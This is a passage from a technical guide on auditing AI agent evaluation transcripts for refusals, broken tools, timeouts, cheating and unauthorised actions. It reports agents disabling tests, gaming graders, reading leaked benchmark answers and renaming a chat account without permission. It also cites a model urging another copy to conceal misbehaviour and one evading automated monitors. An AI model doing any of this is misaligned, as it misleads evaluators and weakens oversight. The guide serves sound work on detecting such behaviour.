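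| Web page that sends the agent from link to link | 97% | 9% | 94% | 91% |
| Prompt that makes the agent's replies unreadable to the software | 100% | 40% | 80% | 86% |
| Invented answer | 64% | 13% | 76% | 72% |
| Prompt with a hidden trigger | 58% | 40% | 59% | 73% |
| Biased answer | 63% | 46% | 59% | 61% |
| False entries in the agents' database | 80% | 75% | 52% | 72% |

Metrics are good at detecting failures that make the agents work longer or repeat themselves, but they barely beat guessing when a failure changes only what the agents say. The combined detector averaged 75% accuracy and took 0.06 seconds per decision. GPT-4o, which was given the agents' inputs and outputs instead of metrics, was 91% accurate on bias but only 55% accurate on the link-following attack, where it flagged 87% of the normal runs.

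These figures are hard to apply to other settings. Each application was a team of three to five agents doing a job such as planning a trip. Half of the test runs were failures, so a larger share of flags would be false in ordinary use, where failures are rarer. Solomon and colleagues also chose the cut-off for flags using runs with known failures, which an evaluator looking for unknown problems won't have. The results varied with the model and the application. When the agents used o3-mini, the accuracy of the metrics rose to 81% on biased answers but fell to 62% on invented answers. On a different agent platform, the metrics detected planted misinformation with 98% accuracy in a story-writing application and 61% in a trip planner.

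The median score suits a group of ten runs, which is too small for a detector that needs thousands of examples. A learned detector makes more sense for an agent that does the same job thousands of times.

### When the model or scaffold changes

A baseline describes a particular system, so it can go out of date when the system changes. Solomon and colleagues tested this on the trip planner, where their detector originally flagged 25% of normal runs. That rose to 27% after they reworded one agent's description, and to 89% after they gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather. With the new tool, the detector still caught every failure, but only because it flagged almost every run.

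They describe retraining as lightweight, and the computation takes only about 1.1 hours on an ordinary processor, but collecting new normal runs can cost far more. Wang estimates that one SWE-bench run with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code costs about $4.28, so 2,000 runs would cost around $8,600. Ten new runs of one task for a median baseline would cost about $43.

An evaluator who can't rerun everything can run a fixed set of tasks in both the old and the new setup. If the new setup uses about 1.6 times as many tokens on each task, the old baseline multiplied by 1.6 will probably still work. If the factor ranges from 0.7 to 4 across tasks, the old baseline can't be rescaled this way, and the new setup needs its own baseline runs.

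A baseline from one scaffold can also be valid in another for some metrics but not others. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that Claude 4 Sonnet took a median of 56 steps in SWE-agent and 60 in OpenHands, so a length baseline would have carried over fairly well. But a baseline for tool use would not have, because the two scaffolds led agents to use different tools, with more scripts for reproducing bugs in SWE-agent and more searches in OpenHands. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so it is also useful to plot each group by date.

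No baseline of this kind can reveal a fault that every run shares. In Wang's data, Kimi K2.5 succeeded on 12% of its AppWorld runs in the plain tool-calling scaffold, by the judge's count, and on 78% in Claude Code. Most runs in the first group failed, so a failed run may not stand out from the others on any metric. The evaluator can see the gap only by comparing groups, with each group's median and success rate treated as a single data point.

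## Diagnosing refusals, broken tools and loops

A run can stand out because the agent refused the task, gave up, repeated itself or had broken tools. Each problem needs a different remedy, but any of them can produce a long failed run with few useful tool calls.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, UK AISI, 2025) traces several such patterns to their causes, using the 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts mentioned earlier.

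### How the UK AISI test worked

Nine models each made ten attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string, the flag. The study labels the models' two developers A and B and numbers each developer's models from oldest to newest, so A4 and B5 are the newest. All nine came out between February 2024 and May 2025, so the rates below don't describe current models.

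The agent had a Python tool, a shell, two tools for examining compiled programs and a submit tool for testing possible flags, with no limit on guesses. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, filled the model's context window (the most text it can process at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Whenever the model sent a message without a tool call, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

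These rules gave the agent no way to stop early. An agent that gave up on its tenth message would keep receiving prompts until it reached a limit, so a long run could contain very little work.

The main score was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The newest model from each developer solved 55%, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. The scores improved steadily and showed no sign of a fault.

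### Why one model called the submit tool 60,000 times

Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 were mostly successes. About 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800 messages, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent these refusals through the submit tool, as if they were flags.

B4 called the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, an average of 85 each. If nearly all the calls came from the 30% of attempts in which it refused, those attempts averaged about 280 calls each. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 made almost no shell or Python calls.

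The token limit probably explains why so many of these runs were the same length. In 400 exchanges that each add 30 tokens to the history, the model processes a cumulative total of about 2.4 million tokens. Runs that repeat the same short refusal therefore reach the limit after about the same number of messages.

B4's refusals did not show up in its tool-call rate, because a refusal sent through the submit tool counts as a tool call. The rate was close to 100%, the best of developer B's models, so someone who looked only at it would have thought B4 was following the scaffold's instructions almost perfectly.

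How much refusals lower the score depends on how they are spread across tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task on 20% of its attempts when it doesn't refuse. Over ten such attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving the task at least once. If it refuses three of the ten, the chance falls to 79%, and if it refuses all ten, the chance is zero. Wynne and Ududec's wording suggests that B4 never attempted about a third of the tasks, which would lower the score more than the same number of refusals spread evenly across all tasks.

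### Agents that gave up

B1, B2 and B3 had tool-call rates below 75%, and two agents were below 50% according to the AI Security Institute's summary. Malformed tool calls are unlikely to explain the low rates, because the log contained almost no such errors.

Message length was a better clue. The median message from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, while the other models' medians were 100 or less. On the ten unsolved tasks, these three models wrote more long messages as the run went on, and the long messages tended to appear where tool calls were missing.

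The messages showed why. A1 began one message "My dearest friend" and said the attempt had failed because it had no access to the program files. B2 thanked the user for participating and said goodbye. Wynne and Ududec call this a soft refusal, or resignation. They had GPT-4.1 label individual messages and found that B1, B2 and B3 declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20–60% of their messages on the unsolved tasks.

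A message like A1's doesn't show whether the files were missing or the agent failed to find them. An evaluator can check by listing the files in a fresh copy of the environment.

Similar counts can also have different causes. The submit tool accounted for 80% of B1's tool calls, similar to B4's pattern, but the reviewers described B1 as stuck in repetitive calls and commentary. An auditor can tell refusals from guesses by reading a few of the submitted strings.

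### Reasoning set to high but hardly used

Wynne and Ududec set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. A3 and A4 used very few of them, while B4 and B5 used about as many reasoning tokens as output tokens.

The token counts don't explain the difference. The scaffold may have failed to pass on the setting, or A3 and A4 may reason little on this kind of task. Both agents also wrote reasoning into comments in their Python scripts. An easy first test would be to send the model one hard question with the same settings, outside the scaffold. If the model reasons at length, the evaluator should look at the scaffold or the tasks.

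A4 was one of the two best models despite using few reasoning tokens. B4 used many, but that didn't mean it was working on the task.

### What the counts revealed and what needed reading

Wynne and Ududec read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks before turning to the metrics, and so learned what to count and search for. They would probably have found B4's refusals anyway through the 800-message runs, but they had already seen some in the sample.

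| Finding | Evidence from counts | Evidence from text |
|---|---|---|
| B4 refused | About 30% of its transcripts had some 800 messages, 60,000 submit calls | A stock refusal appeared in 30% of its transcripts |
| B5 refused or triggered policy warnings | No clear sign | A stock refusal appeared in 10% of its transcripts, a usage-policy warning in 31% |
| B1, B2 and B3 gave up | Tool-call rates below 75% | 20–60% of their messages on unsolved tasks expressed resignation |
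| A3 and A4 hardly used reasoning mode | Few reasoning tokens | None needed |
| A4 kept switching between approaches | No clear sign | Manual reading |

B5's results are the best argument for keyword searches. It was one of the two highest-scoring models, and none of its counts stood out the way B4's did, but almost a third of its transcripts contained a policy warning.

Wynne and Ududec couldn't determine how many more tasks the models would have solved without these problems. If B4 solved 20% of its attempts and refused 30%, for example, its success rate without refusals could be anywhere from 20% (if it failed all the refused attempts) to 50% (if it solved them all). It would have solved 29% of the attempts it didn't refuse, but that rate applies to the refused ones only if they were equally hard. Narrowing the range would take new runs with a different prompt, a different scaffold or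 a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and they didn't test which of these would help. They also ran the message labelling on only some of the transcripts and spot-checked the results.

Whether a refusal is a fault in an evaluation depends on the evaluation's purpose. A test of what an attacker could do with a model whose safeguards had failed would underestimate the danger if the model refused. In a test of the product that customers use, a refusal is a valid result.

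### Refusals in newer models

Resignation seemed to be disappearing even within the case study, since A4 and B5 almost never triggered the message labels, but refusals are still common on some tasks.

*Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents, including Claude Opus 5, on 89 terminal tasks under different restrictions on what they could do. Safety refusals or flags appeared in 98 runs, all on 16 of the tasks, and ended 73 of those runs. Graders marked 70 of the 73 as failures, but the study's restrictions made 19 of those 70 impossible to pass, so the other 51 might otherwise have succeeded. Because the refusals cluster on a few tasks, an agent can have a low average refusal rate and still never really attempt a particular task.

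Refusal rates also vary a lot between tests. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time in one comparison and 13% of the hard challenges in another, where most models almost never refused. When GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused, it always used the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", but other models explained their refusals, so a search for stock phrases could miss them.

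The newest version of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands, has the same problem. According to the notes for version 4.0 (2026), the remaining errors are largely refusals and answers that exceed the model's output limit. The maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that a newer model, GPT-5.4, also tended to give up on difficult tasks. It did so more often in a simple scaffold called Terminus-2 than in Codex, so the model isn't the only cause. The instructions can also make an agent look as if it has given up. Kapoor and colleagues found that AssistantBench's instruction not to guess led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold answers even when it had found the right information.

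Software can catch many refusals during a run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) treats a message as a refusal if it contains text, has no tool call and matches a list of apology or policy phrases, or if the provider reports that its content filter was triggered. The first detection normally ends the run, which avoids hundreds of repeated apologies. But the phrase rule skips messages with tool calls and would have missed B4's refusals through the submit tool, so a detector should search the contents of tool calls too.

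Evaluators also disagree about how to score refusals. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, *Beyond Success Rate* counts refused attempts as failures and reports the refusal rate separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test, leaves refused and errored runs out of its pass rate. If an agent solves 40 of 100 runs and refuses 20, the first method gives 40% and the second gives 50%. Publishing the number of solved, refused and total runs lets readers calculate either rate.

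### Broken tools and repeated errors

Tool errors are so common that a single error explains little. Kapoor and colleagues studied 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and found that agents on the two scientific programming benchmarks almost always had at least one failed tool call, even in successful runs. Agents that recovered from a failed call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Counting unrecovered errors is therefore more useful than counting all errors.

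In roughly 40% of failed tasks in the same transcripts, agents met at least one obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a missing code library. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles didn't cause all of those failures. Fixing the fault and running the test again gives stronger evidence. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by Transluce, a research organisation, in which installing missing Python packages alone raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10%.

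Missing programs are rare on some benchmarks. *Terminal Agents* (2026) searched for recognisable command failures, such as a missing command, a wrong path or a denied permission. The rate of these failures rounded to 0.0% on all four benchmarks it examined, though the search patterns may have been too narrow. A low average can still hide a serious fault, because a missing program that breaks every attempt at one of 89 tasks lowers the score by only 1.1 percentage points.

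Failure labels can also be misleading. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) reports "tool failure" in 95.4% of its unsuccessful runs, but it uses the term to mean that the agent omitted or misdirected updates to things like calendars and emails. Someone who took this to mean broken tools would try to repair the wrong thing.

When an agent keeps repeating a failing call, the evaluator can run that call by hand in a fresh environment. If it also fails there, a broken tool is probably causing the loop. If it works, the agent probably broke the call by changing something earlier in the run.

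In the tests for *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), temporary faults such as timeouts and locked databases cleared on half of all retries, while missing files and denied permissions never did. At that rate, a temporary fault would persist through five retries 3% of the time. Real outages can last longer, so the retries should be a few minutes apart.

Error counts miss tools that return wrong answers without an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) created such faults by changing the value a tool returned while keeping its format. An evaluator can find these faults by calling each tool with an input whose correct output is known.

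An agent can loop and still complete its task. Shi and colleagues found that, on easy tasks, weaker models often reached the right answer after misunderstanding instructions and repeating tool calls. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the weaker models used about six times as many tokens as the strongest models.

### Timeouts and infrastructure

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they repaired these, more than half of failed runs still ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, though the models tested in each were different.

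To find out how much of this was due to slowness, the researchers extended the time limits to up to 32 times the original. With GPT-5.4, this closed a gap of about 20 percentage points between Codex and Terminus-2, and with GPT-5.4 mini it reduced a 30-point gap to 5. Most of the apparent difference in ability between the two scaffolds was therefore a difference in speed. A timed-out run could also still pass, because the graders checked whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs they graded did.

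Giving an agent more time doesn't help if the task can't be completed. Shi and colleagues found four tasks from GAIA2, a test of general assistants, in which their own software never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for. Every run of these tasks timed out, whatever the agent did.

Running a known correct solution through the same environment and grader can expose such faults without an agent. Buchanan and colleagues used this check to find tasks that had broken since release because a package or web page had changed. This problem affected 12 of the 28 faulty tasks. A correct solution that passes doesn't prove the task is sound, because the grader may still reject other valid solutions. In 16 of the 28, the grader's requirements didn't match the instructions.

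A broken environment can also raise scores. In one task, a faulty build left the grader without the right answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong ones. After the repair, the success rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

Some runs fail before the agent has a fair chance. Before analysing the causes of failure, Buchanan and colleagues removed roughly 27% of trials because of problems such as login errors, provider interruptions and crashed sandboxes. If 27% of an agent's trials are invalid and it solves half of the rest, counting the invalid trials as failures would lower its score from 50% to about 37%.

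The amount of memory also matters. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different amounts of memory and processing power. The strictest setting killed a run as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount of memory.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
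| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within random variation |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 percentage points |

Tripling the resources removed most of the errors but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the cap raised the score by more than the remaining errors could explain, because the agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages. On one task, some models under the tight limits ran out of memory during installation, before writing any of the solution. The infrastructure error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many points an agent lost to the limits.

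Five times the memory raised the SWE-bench score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. That threshold seems sensible for coding tests, but a test that needs more memory may require a larger one.

### Choosing the cheapest check

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces faults into an agent's environment while keeping the model and task the same. An evaluator can do the reverse by fixing a suspected fault and rerunning a few attempts. This is the best test of whether the fault mattered, but it takes more resources than most of the checks below, so it makes sense to try those first.

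| Pattern in the metrics | Likely causes | Cheapest check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of submit calls and little other work | Refusal, guessing, a loop | Read ten of the submitted strings |
| Falling tool-call rate and longer messages | Giving up, unclear instructions, tool calls written as plain text | Read the last few model messages |
| Very short failed run | Refusal, provider block, crash at the start | Look up the end reason and status code, then read the last message |
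| Same call with the same error many times | Broken tool, damage the agent did earlier | Run the call by hand in a fresh environment |
| Burst of errors that stops after some retries | Overloaded provider, locked database | See whether other runs had errors at the same time |
| Every agent fails one task | Faulty environment or grader, very hard task | Run a known correct solution, then read one failed attempt |
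| Timeouts while tool calls continue | Slow model, busy provider, tight limit, a loop | Check model latency and repeated calls, then extend the limit for a few runs |
| Timeouts after a long silence | Hung command, an event that never comes | Find the last operation that started but didn't finish |
| Runs that end during installation or large tests | Too little memory, faulty package | Check whether the system killed the process for exceeding its memory |
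| Few reasoning tokens at a high setting | Setting not passed on, missing provider data, a model that reasons little | Send one hard question with the same settings outside the scaffold |
| Different scores from the same setup on different days | Random variation, provider load, changed model or packages | Rerun a small fixed set of tasks several times and compare errors and latency |

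## Looking for cheating and unauthorised actions

Cheating can make a run unusually short if the agent finds a shortcut, or unusually long if it spends hours looking for one, so comparing runs with the baselines described earlier will reveal some of it. The baselines are much less useful for detecting unauthorised actions.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it was implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an agent that finds a published answer by accident and uses it has also cheated. They call this solution contamination. Their other category, grader gaming, is exploiting a weakness in the automatic scoring.

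### What CAISI found in its old transcripts

CAISI went back through transcripts it had collected for other purposes. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how several language models reviewed each transcript, using a list of known cheating methods and information about the intended solution. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

| Test | What agents did | Runs solved by cheating (at least) |
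|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up flags and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed a server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

Models and tasks vary a lot around these averages. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five runs that passed by tailoring the code to the tests. All five were by o4-mini and made up 1% of its 498 runs. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known software flaw, the cheating clustered by task because several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks. Comparing each run with others on the same task could miss this cheating if most of the successful runs used the loophole, because a run that used it would look normal.

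Many of these shortcuts seem quick. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. It sent the server endless random data instead, which took a single command. Disabling a check in a program can also take one edit.

A suspiciously short successful run is only weak evidence of cheating, because cheating is rare and honest runs vary in length. Suppose 1,000 successful runs include three cheats, and a flag for short runs catches two of them along with 2% of the honest runs. Of the 22 flagged runs, 20 are honest. Reading 22 transcripts is feasible, and reading transcripts at random works much worse. At a rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 50 has only a 14% chance of including a cheat, and a 95% chance would take about 1,000 transcripts. CAISI also warns in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that spot checks may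 miss behaviour this infrequent.

Cheating failed much more often than it succeeded, so an auditor who looks only at successful cheating would miss most of it. All 14 models in one Cybench comparison tried at least once to guess a flag from clues in the task description, and some did so on most of their attempts, but CAISI found that guessing never worked. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the test files, which the scoring system restores before grading. An evaluator could find much of the guessing by counting submit calls, but a few edits to test files would hardly affect any measure of effort.

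### Cutting the reasoning short

A model can take a shortcut and still write pages of plausible reasoning, so the length of the reasoning is a poor measure of the work behind an answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure how early in the reasoning the model could already have given an answer that passes. They call the method TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC is the area under a curve. It works like this:

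1. Cut the model's reasoning off at several points along its length.
2. At each point, make the model answer at once. The researchers sampled five answers for each maths problem and one program for each coding problem.
3. Calculate the reward at each point, which is the share of the five answers that the grader accepts or the share of tests that the program passes.
4. Plot the reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. The area under the curve is the TRACE score.
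5. Flag the response if its score is higher than the average for the same model before training, when the researchers assume it didn't cheat.

Here are two invented responses that both pass in the end.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Reward, response with a shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

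A response that uses a shortcut and one that doesn't could both be 800 tokens long. With the shortcut, the model could have given a passing answer almost from the start, so it didn't need most of its reasoning to pass.

To test the method, the researchers planted loopholes and trained small models until the models exploited them. In one maths test, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. In one coding test, the prompt contained the solution and told the model not to use it. In another, the grader accepted any program that contained the word "else". The researchers identified cheating by giving the model a wrong hint or by grading its answer without the loophole.

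One of the maths questions asked how many carrots a horse could earn by jumping around a chessboard. The model calculated a net gain of 2 carrots but then answered 0, the "problem number" given in the hint. It justified the 0 by writing that the horse would always pay more in rent than it earned, and didn't mention where the number came from.

The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning and judged whether it was honest. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of cheats caught with the share of flags that were correct. A perfect score is 1. In a test where a single model answered questions with and without the hint, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in maths, while the larger model levelled off at about 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1.

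Reasoning length, by contrast, changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model was learning to cheat, so counting reasoning tokens would not have helped detect cheating in these experiments.

TRACE can also help when the evaluator doesn't know what the loophole is. Wang, Joshi and colleagues split responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and the language model identified the disguised problem numbers. It didn't identify them when the groups were based on the larger model's verdicts.

 

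To use TRACE, the evaluator needs the model's full reasoning, which some providers withhold, and a way to make the model answer partway through it. In one of the coding tests, the smallest model learned to skip reasoning entirely, so TRACE had no reasoning to cut short.

A model may also score high without cheating, for example by guessing the answer to a multiple-choice question straight away or by reasoning long after it has solved an easy problem. If the model already cheated before training, the threshold is too high and can miss later cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also expect that a model penalised for high scores during training would learn to cheat in ways that keep the score low.

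The experiments covered single answers to maths and coding questions. In an agent's run, later reasoning depends on tool results, so cutting the run at 25% also requires restoring the files and programs to their state at that point. An approximation that takes less work would be to save the agent's work at intervals and grade each version afterwards. A version that passes very early would be worth checking, although an honest agent may fix a simple bug in its first few steps and spend the rest of the run testing the fix.

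TRACE assumes that cheating is easier than solving the task. When the researchers disguised the hint as a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12, the model took longer to learn to cheat. It also had to write the calculation down, which made the cheating easier for the larger model to spot. Shortcuts that take more work may therefore be easier to find in the text or the token count.

### Eleven leaked answers on BrowseComp

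BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on it with a main agent that could only delegate work and sub-agents that searched. According to the March 2026 changes to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an improved cheating check flagged 11 questions the agents had answered from leaked benchmark material.

*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* (The Decoder) reports that the model worked out which test it was taking in two of these runs. One run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (ypyl, 2026), a short news note on Anthropic's findings. The median was therefore about 1.1 million tokens, and almost any rule for flagging long runs would have caught this one.

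The rule would have worked only if the log included the sub-agents. Anthropic limited the main agent to 1 million tokens in total, so at least 39.5 million tokens must have come from the sub-agents.

The flag would also have been right partly by luck. The Decoder reports that in one case the model processed around 30 million tokens in ordinary searches before it changed its approach. If this was the same run, about three-quarters of the tokens came before any cheating. An honest agent that kept searching until it gave up could have used as many.

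Checking token counts would probably not have revealed most of the other nine. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran the 11 questions again, the agents answered eight correctly, so they could answer at least six of the nine by ordinary searching. An agent that comes across a leaked answer during such a search may finish somewhat early, but its run would otherwise look like an honest one.

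Normal variation would hide a modest reduction in token use. In tests with a single agent, Anthropic found that most questions didn't use the full token limit, but raising it from 1 million to 10 million helped considerably on very hard ones. If a leak shortened a run from 3 million tokens to 0.8 million, the run would be close to the median and look more ordinary than it would have without the leak.

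The 10-million-token limit means that a single agent could not have produced a 40.5-million-token run. The improved check still found three cases in the best single-agent test that an earlier check had missed. The Decoder reports rates of 0.87% with several agents and 0.24% with one, or 11 and 3 questions. If both setups were equally prone to the problem, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The real difference may be smaller, because the three single-agent cases don't include any that the earlier check had caught.

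In 16 other runs, the model tried and failed to get the benchmark's answers. Four of these never produced a usable answer, because the model had switched from working on the question to searching for the benchmark. An evaluator who checked only correct answers for cheating would have missed those four.

The leaks barely changed the overall score, which fell from 86.81% to 86.57% after the reruns. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, as it did with the three single-agent cases, the score would have been 85.94%.

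### When the result depends on how cheating counts

Cheating made a much larger difference when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

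| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

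The estimates differ so much partly because they depend heavily on a few long tasks. Suppose a model solves almost every short task, but of the ten long tasks in the set, it solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate on these ten is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore below, at or above the length of these tasks, depending only on the scoring rule.

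Counting cheating as failure seems the best default, because the agent hasn't shown that it can do the task. This may understate the model's ability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. In METR's case, excluding them also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

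A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the tasks again, as Anthropic did for its 11 questions. This costs more, and the agent may find another loophole. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. Those scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

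An auditor should therefore choose which transcripts to read by how much each one could affect the result, as well as by its metrics. In the example with ten long tasks, missing one of the four cheats would raise the measured success rate from 30% to 40%. Reading every success on the longest tasks is worthwhile, even if the token counts look normal.

### Two changes in 98 actions

An unauthorised action may take no more effort than any other. The clearest example is the run in which an agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner". In their study of failed runs, Wang and colleagues note that the agent's 98 actions over 22 minutes made only two changes outside the agent: the new account name and a message to the wrong colleague. The task didn't authorise the agent to change the user directory.

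Both changes came before the 81 turns of waiting, so they were among roughly the first 17 actions. An evaluator who divided the run into windows would notice the waiting and might work back to the renaming. But the agent waited only because nobody answered. If the colleague had replied with the repository's location, the agent might have finished in 25 actions and passed. The account would still have had the wrong name, and neither the score nor the token count would have given anyone a reason to read the transcript.

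The damage can also outlast the run. Restoring the agent to an earlier state wouldn't change the account name back, because the name is stored in another system. Wang and colleagues point out that agent frameworks often don't record which external effects have already happened, so the evaluator may have no list of what to undo.

A scanner that reads the transcript could catch the renaming but might miss changes that the transcript barely records. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model usually sees only tool outputs, error messages and fragments of logs, while the real changes happen in files, programs and the shell. If an agent runs a script that deletes 500 files and prints "done", the transcript may contain one tool call and one word of output.

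### Counting changes, destinations and denials

Evaluators should therefore add three counts to the minimal record for each run. Unlike token counts and timing, these measure what the agent did to its environment.

| Count | How to collect it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| External changes | Log writes to files, databases and accounts, and messages sent | A renamed account, edited test files | Reading a leaked answer, a permitted change with harmful content |
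| New network destinations | Log every address the sandbox tries to reach, including blocked ones | Answers looked up on an unexpected site | Leaks on permitted sites or inside the sandbox |
| Permission errors | Count denied requests for each file, account or service | Repeated attempts to get past a restriction | Actions that the environment wrongly allows |

Comparing an agent's external changes with those the task requires is more useful than counting them. The Alex Turner task required at least three changes: a message to Alex, a cloned repository and a running server. The agent made two, so a rule that flags high totals would have missed the problem. A list of expected changes reveals it, because the renamed account isn't on the list and the cloned repository is missing from the agent's changes. Someone has to write this list once for each task.

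Comparing the environment before and after a run is an easy way to begin, but it misses anything the agent changed and then changed back, so a running log is better. The log should also identify who made each change, because the harness can act too. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 runs of one multi-agent system, a provider's content filter had stopped the main agent and the harness had then submitted a final answer that no agent wrote.

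Network destinations are most informative when agents have little reason to go online. CAISI found that its agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes visited documentation and reference sites for legitimate reasons. It has since decided to run coding tests offline and to limit cybersecurity tests to package installation and approved sites, while still monitoring what the agents try to reach. Under rules like these, even one blocked request to an unfamiliar address is worth checking. On BrowseComp, a single run can visit dozens of sites, so checking visits against a list of sites known to host the benchmark's answers would work better than counting unfamiliar addresses, which would produce mostly noise.

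An agent can find the answer even at an approved network address. One of o3's methods on SWE-bench Verified was to install the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the corrected code. In a log of network addresses, this looks the same as installing a package that the task needs.

Permission errors need context, because agents also trigger them by accident, for example by trying to write to the wrong folder. One denied request followed by a different plan is ordinary, but ten denied requests for the same file, followed by a successful read through another account, would be a good reason to open the transcript. The Alex Turner agent would probably have caused no permission errors when it renamed the account, because it was logged in as an administrator.

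The software that collects these counts should run outside the environment the agent controls. METR says OpenAI reported incidents to it in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors. Even if an agent can write a harmless explanation for an action, it may be unable to delete the record of that action from a log it can't reach.

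All three counts can look normal when an agent cheats with actions the task allows. On CVE-Bench, an agent can contact the expected address and cause the expected crash by flooding the server. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent can disable a check by editing the code it was asked to edit. A reader or scanner can't recognise either as cheating without information about how the task was supposed to be solved.

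## Checking flagged runs against their transcripts

Disabling a check in a program or renaming a chat account leaves little trace in the metrics, so an evaluator who suspects something has to open the transcript. Reading is slow, which raises the questions of which transcripts to open and how far to trust a language model that does part of the reading. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, written by UK AISI with CAISI, METR and others, recommends an order of work. For someone who already has run-level metrics, it amounts to this:

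1. Choose some runs by their metrics and others at random.
2. Read them, at least a few in full.
3. Define the pattern to look for.
4. Build a scanner that searches for it.
5. Compare the scanner's labels with labels from people.
6. Count how often the pattern occurs, and in which runs.

According to the paper, reviewers should not rush through the transcripts, though much of the advice in this field comes from informal experience rather than systematic tests.

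### Choosing transcripts and reading the unflagged ones

Besides runs close to a limit and successes with very few steps, *Seven simple steps* recommends reading tasks on which the same agent's results vary a lot, and cases where an agent solved a hard task but failed easier ones. Each choice reflects a guess about what a problem looks like in the metrics, so the evaluator also needs to read some randomly chosen runs.

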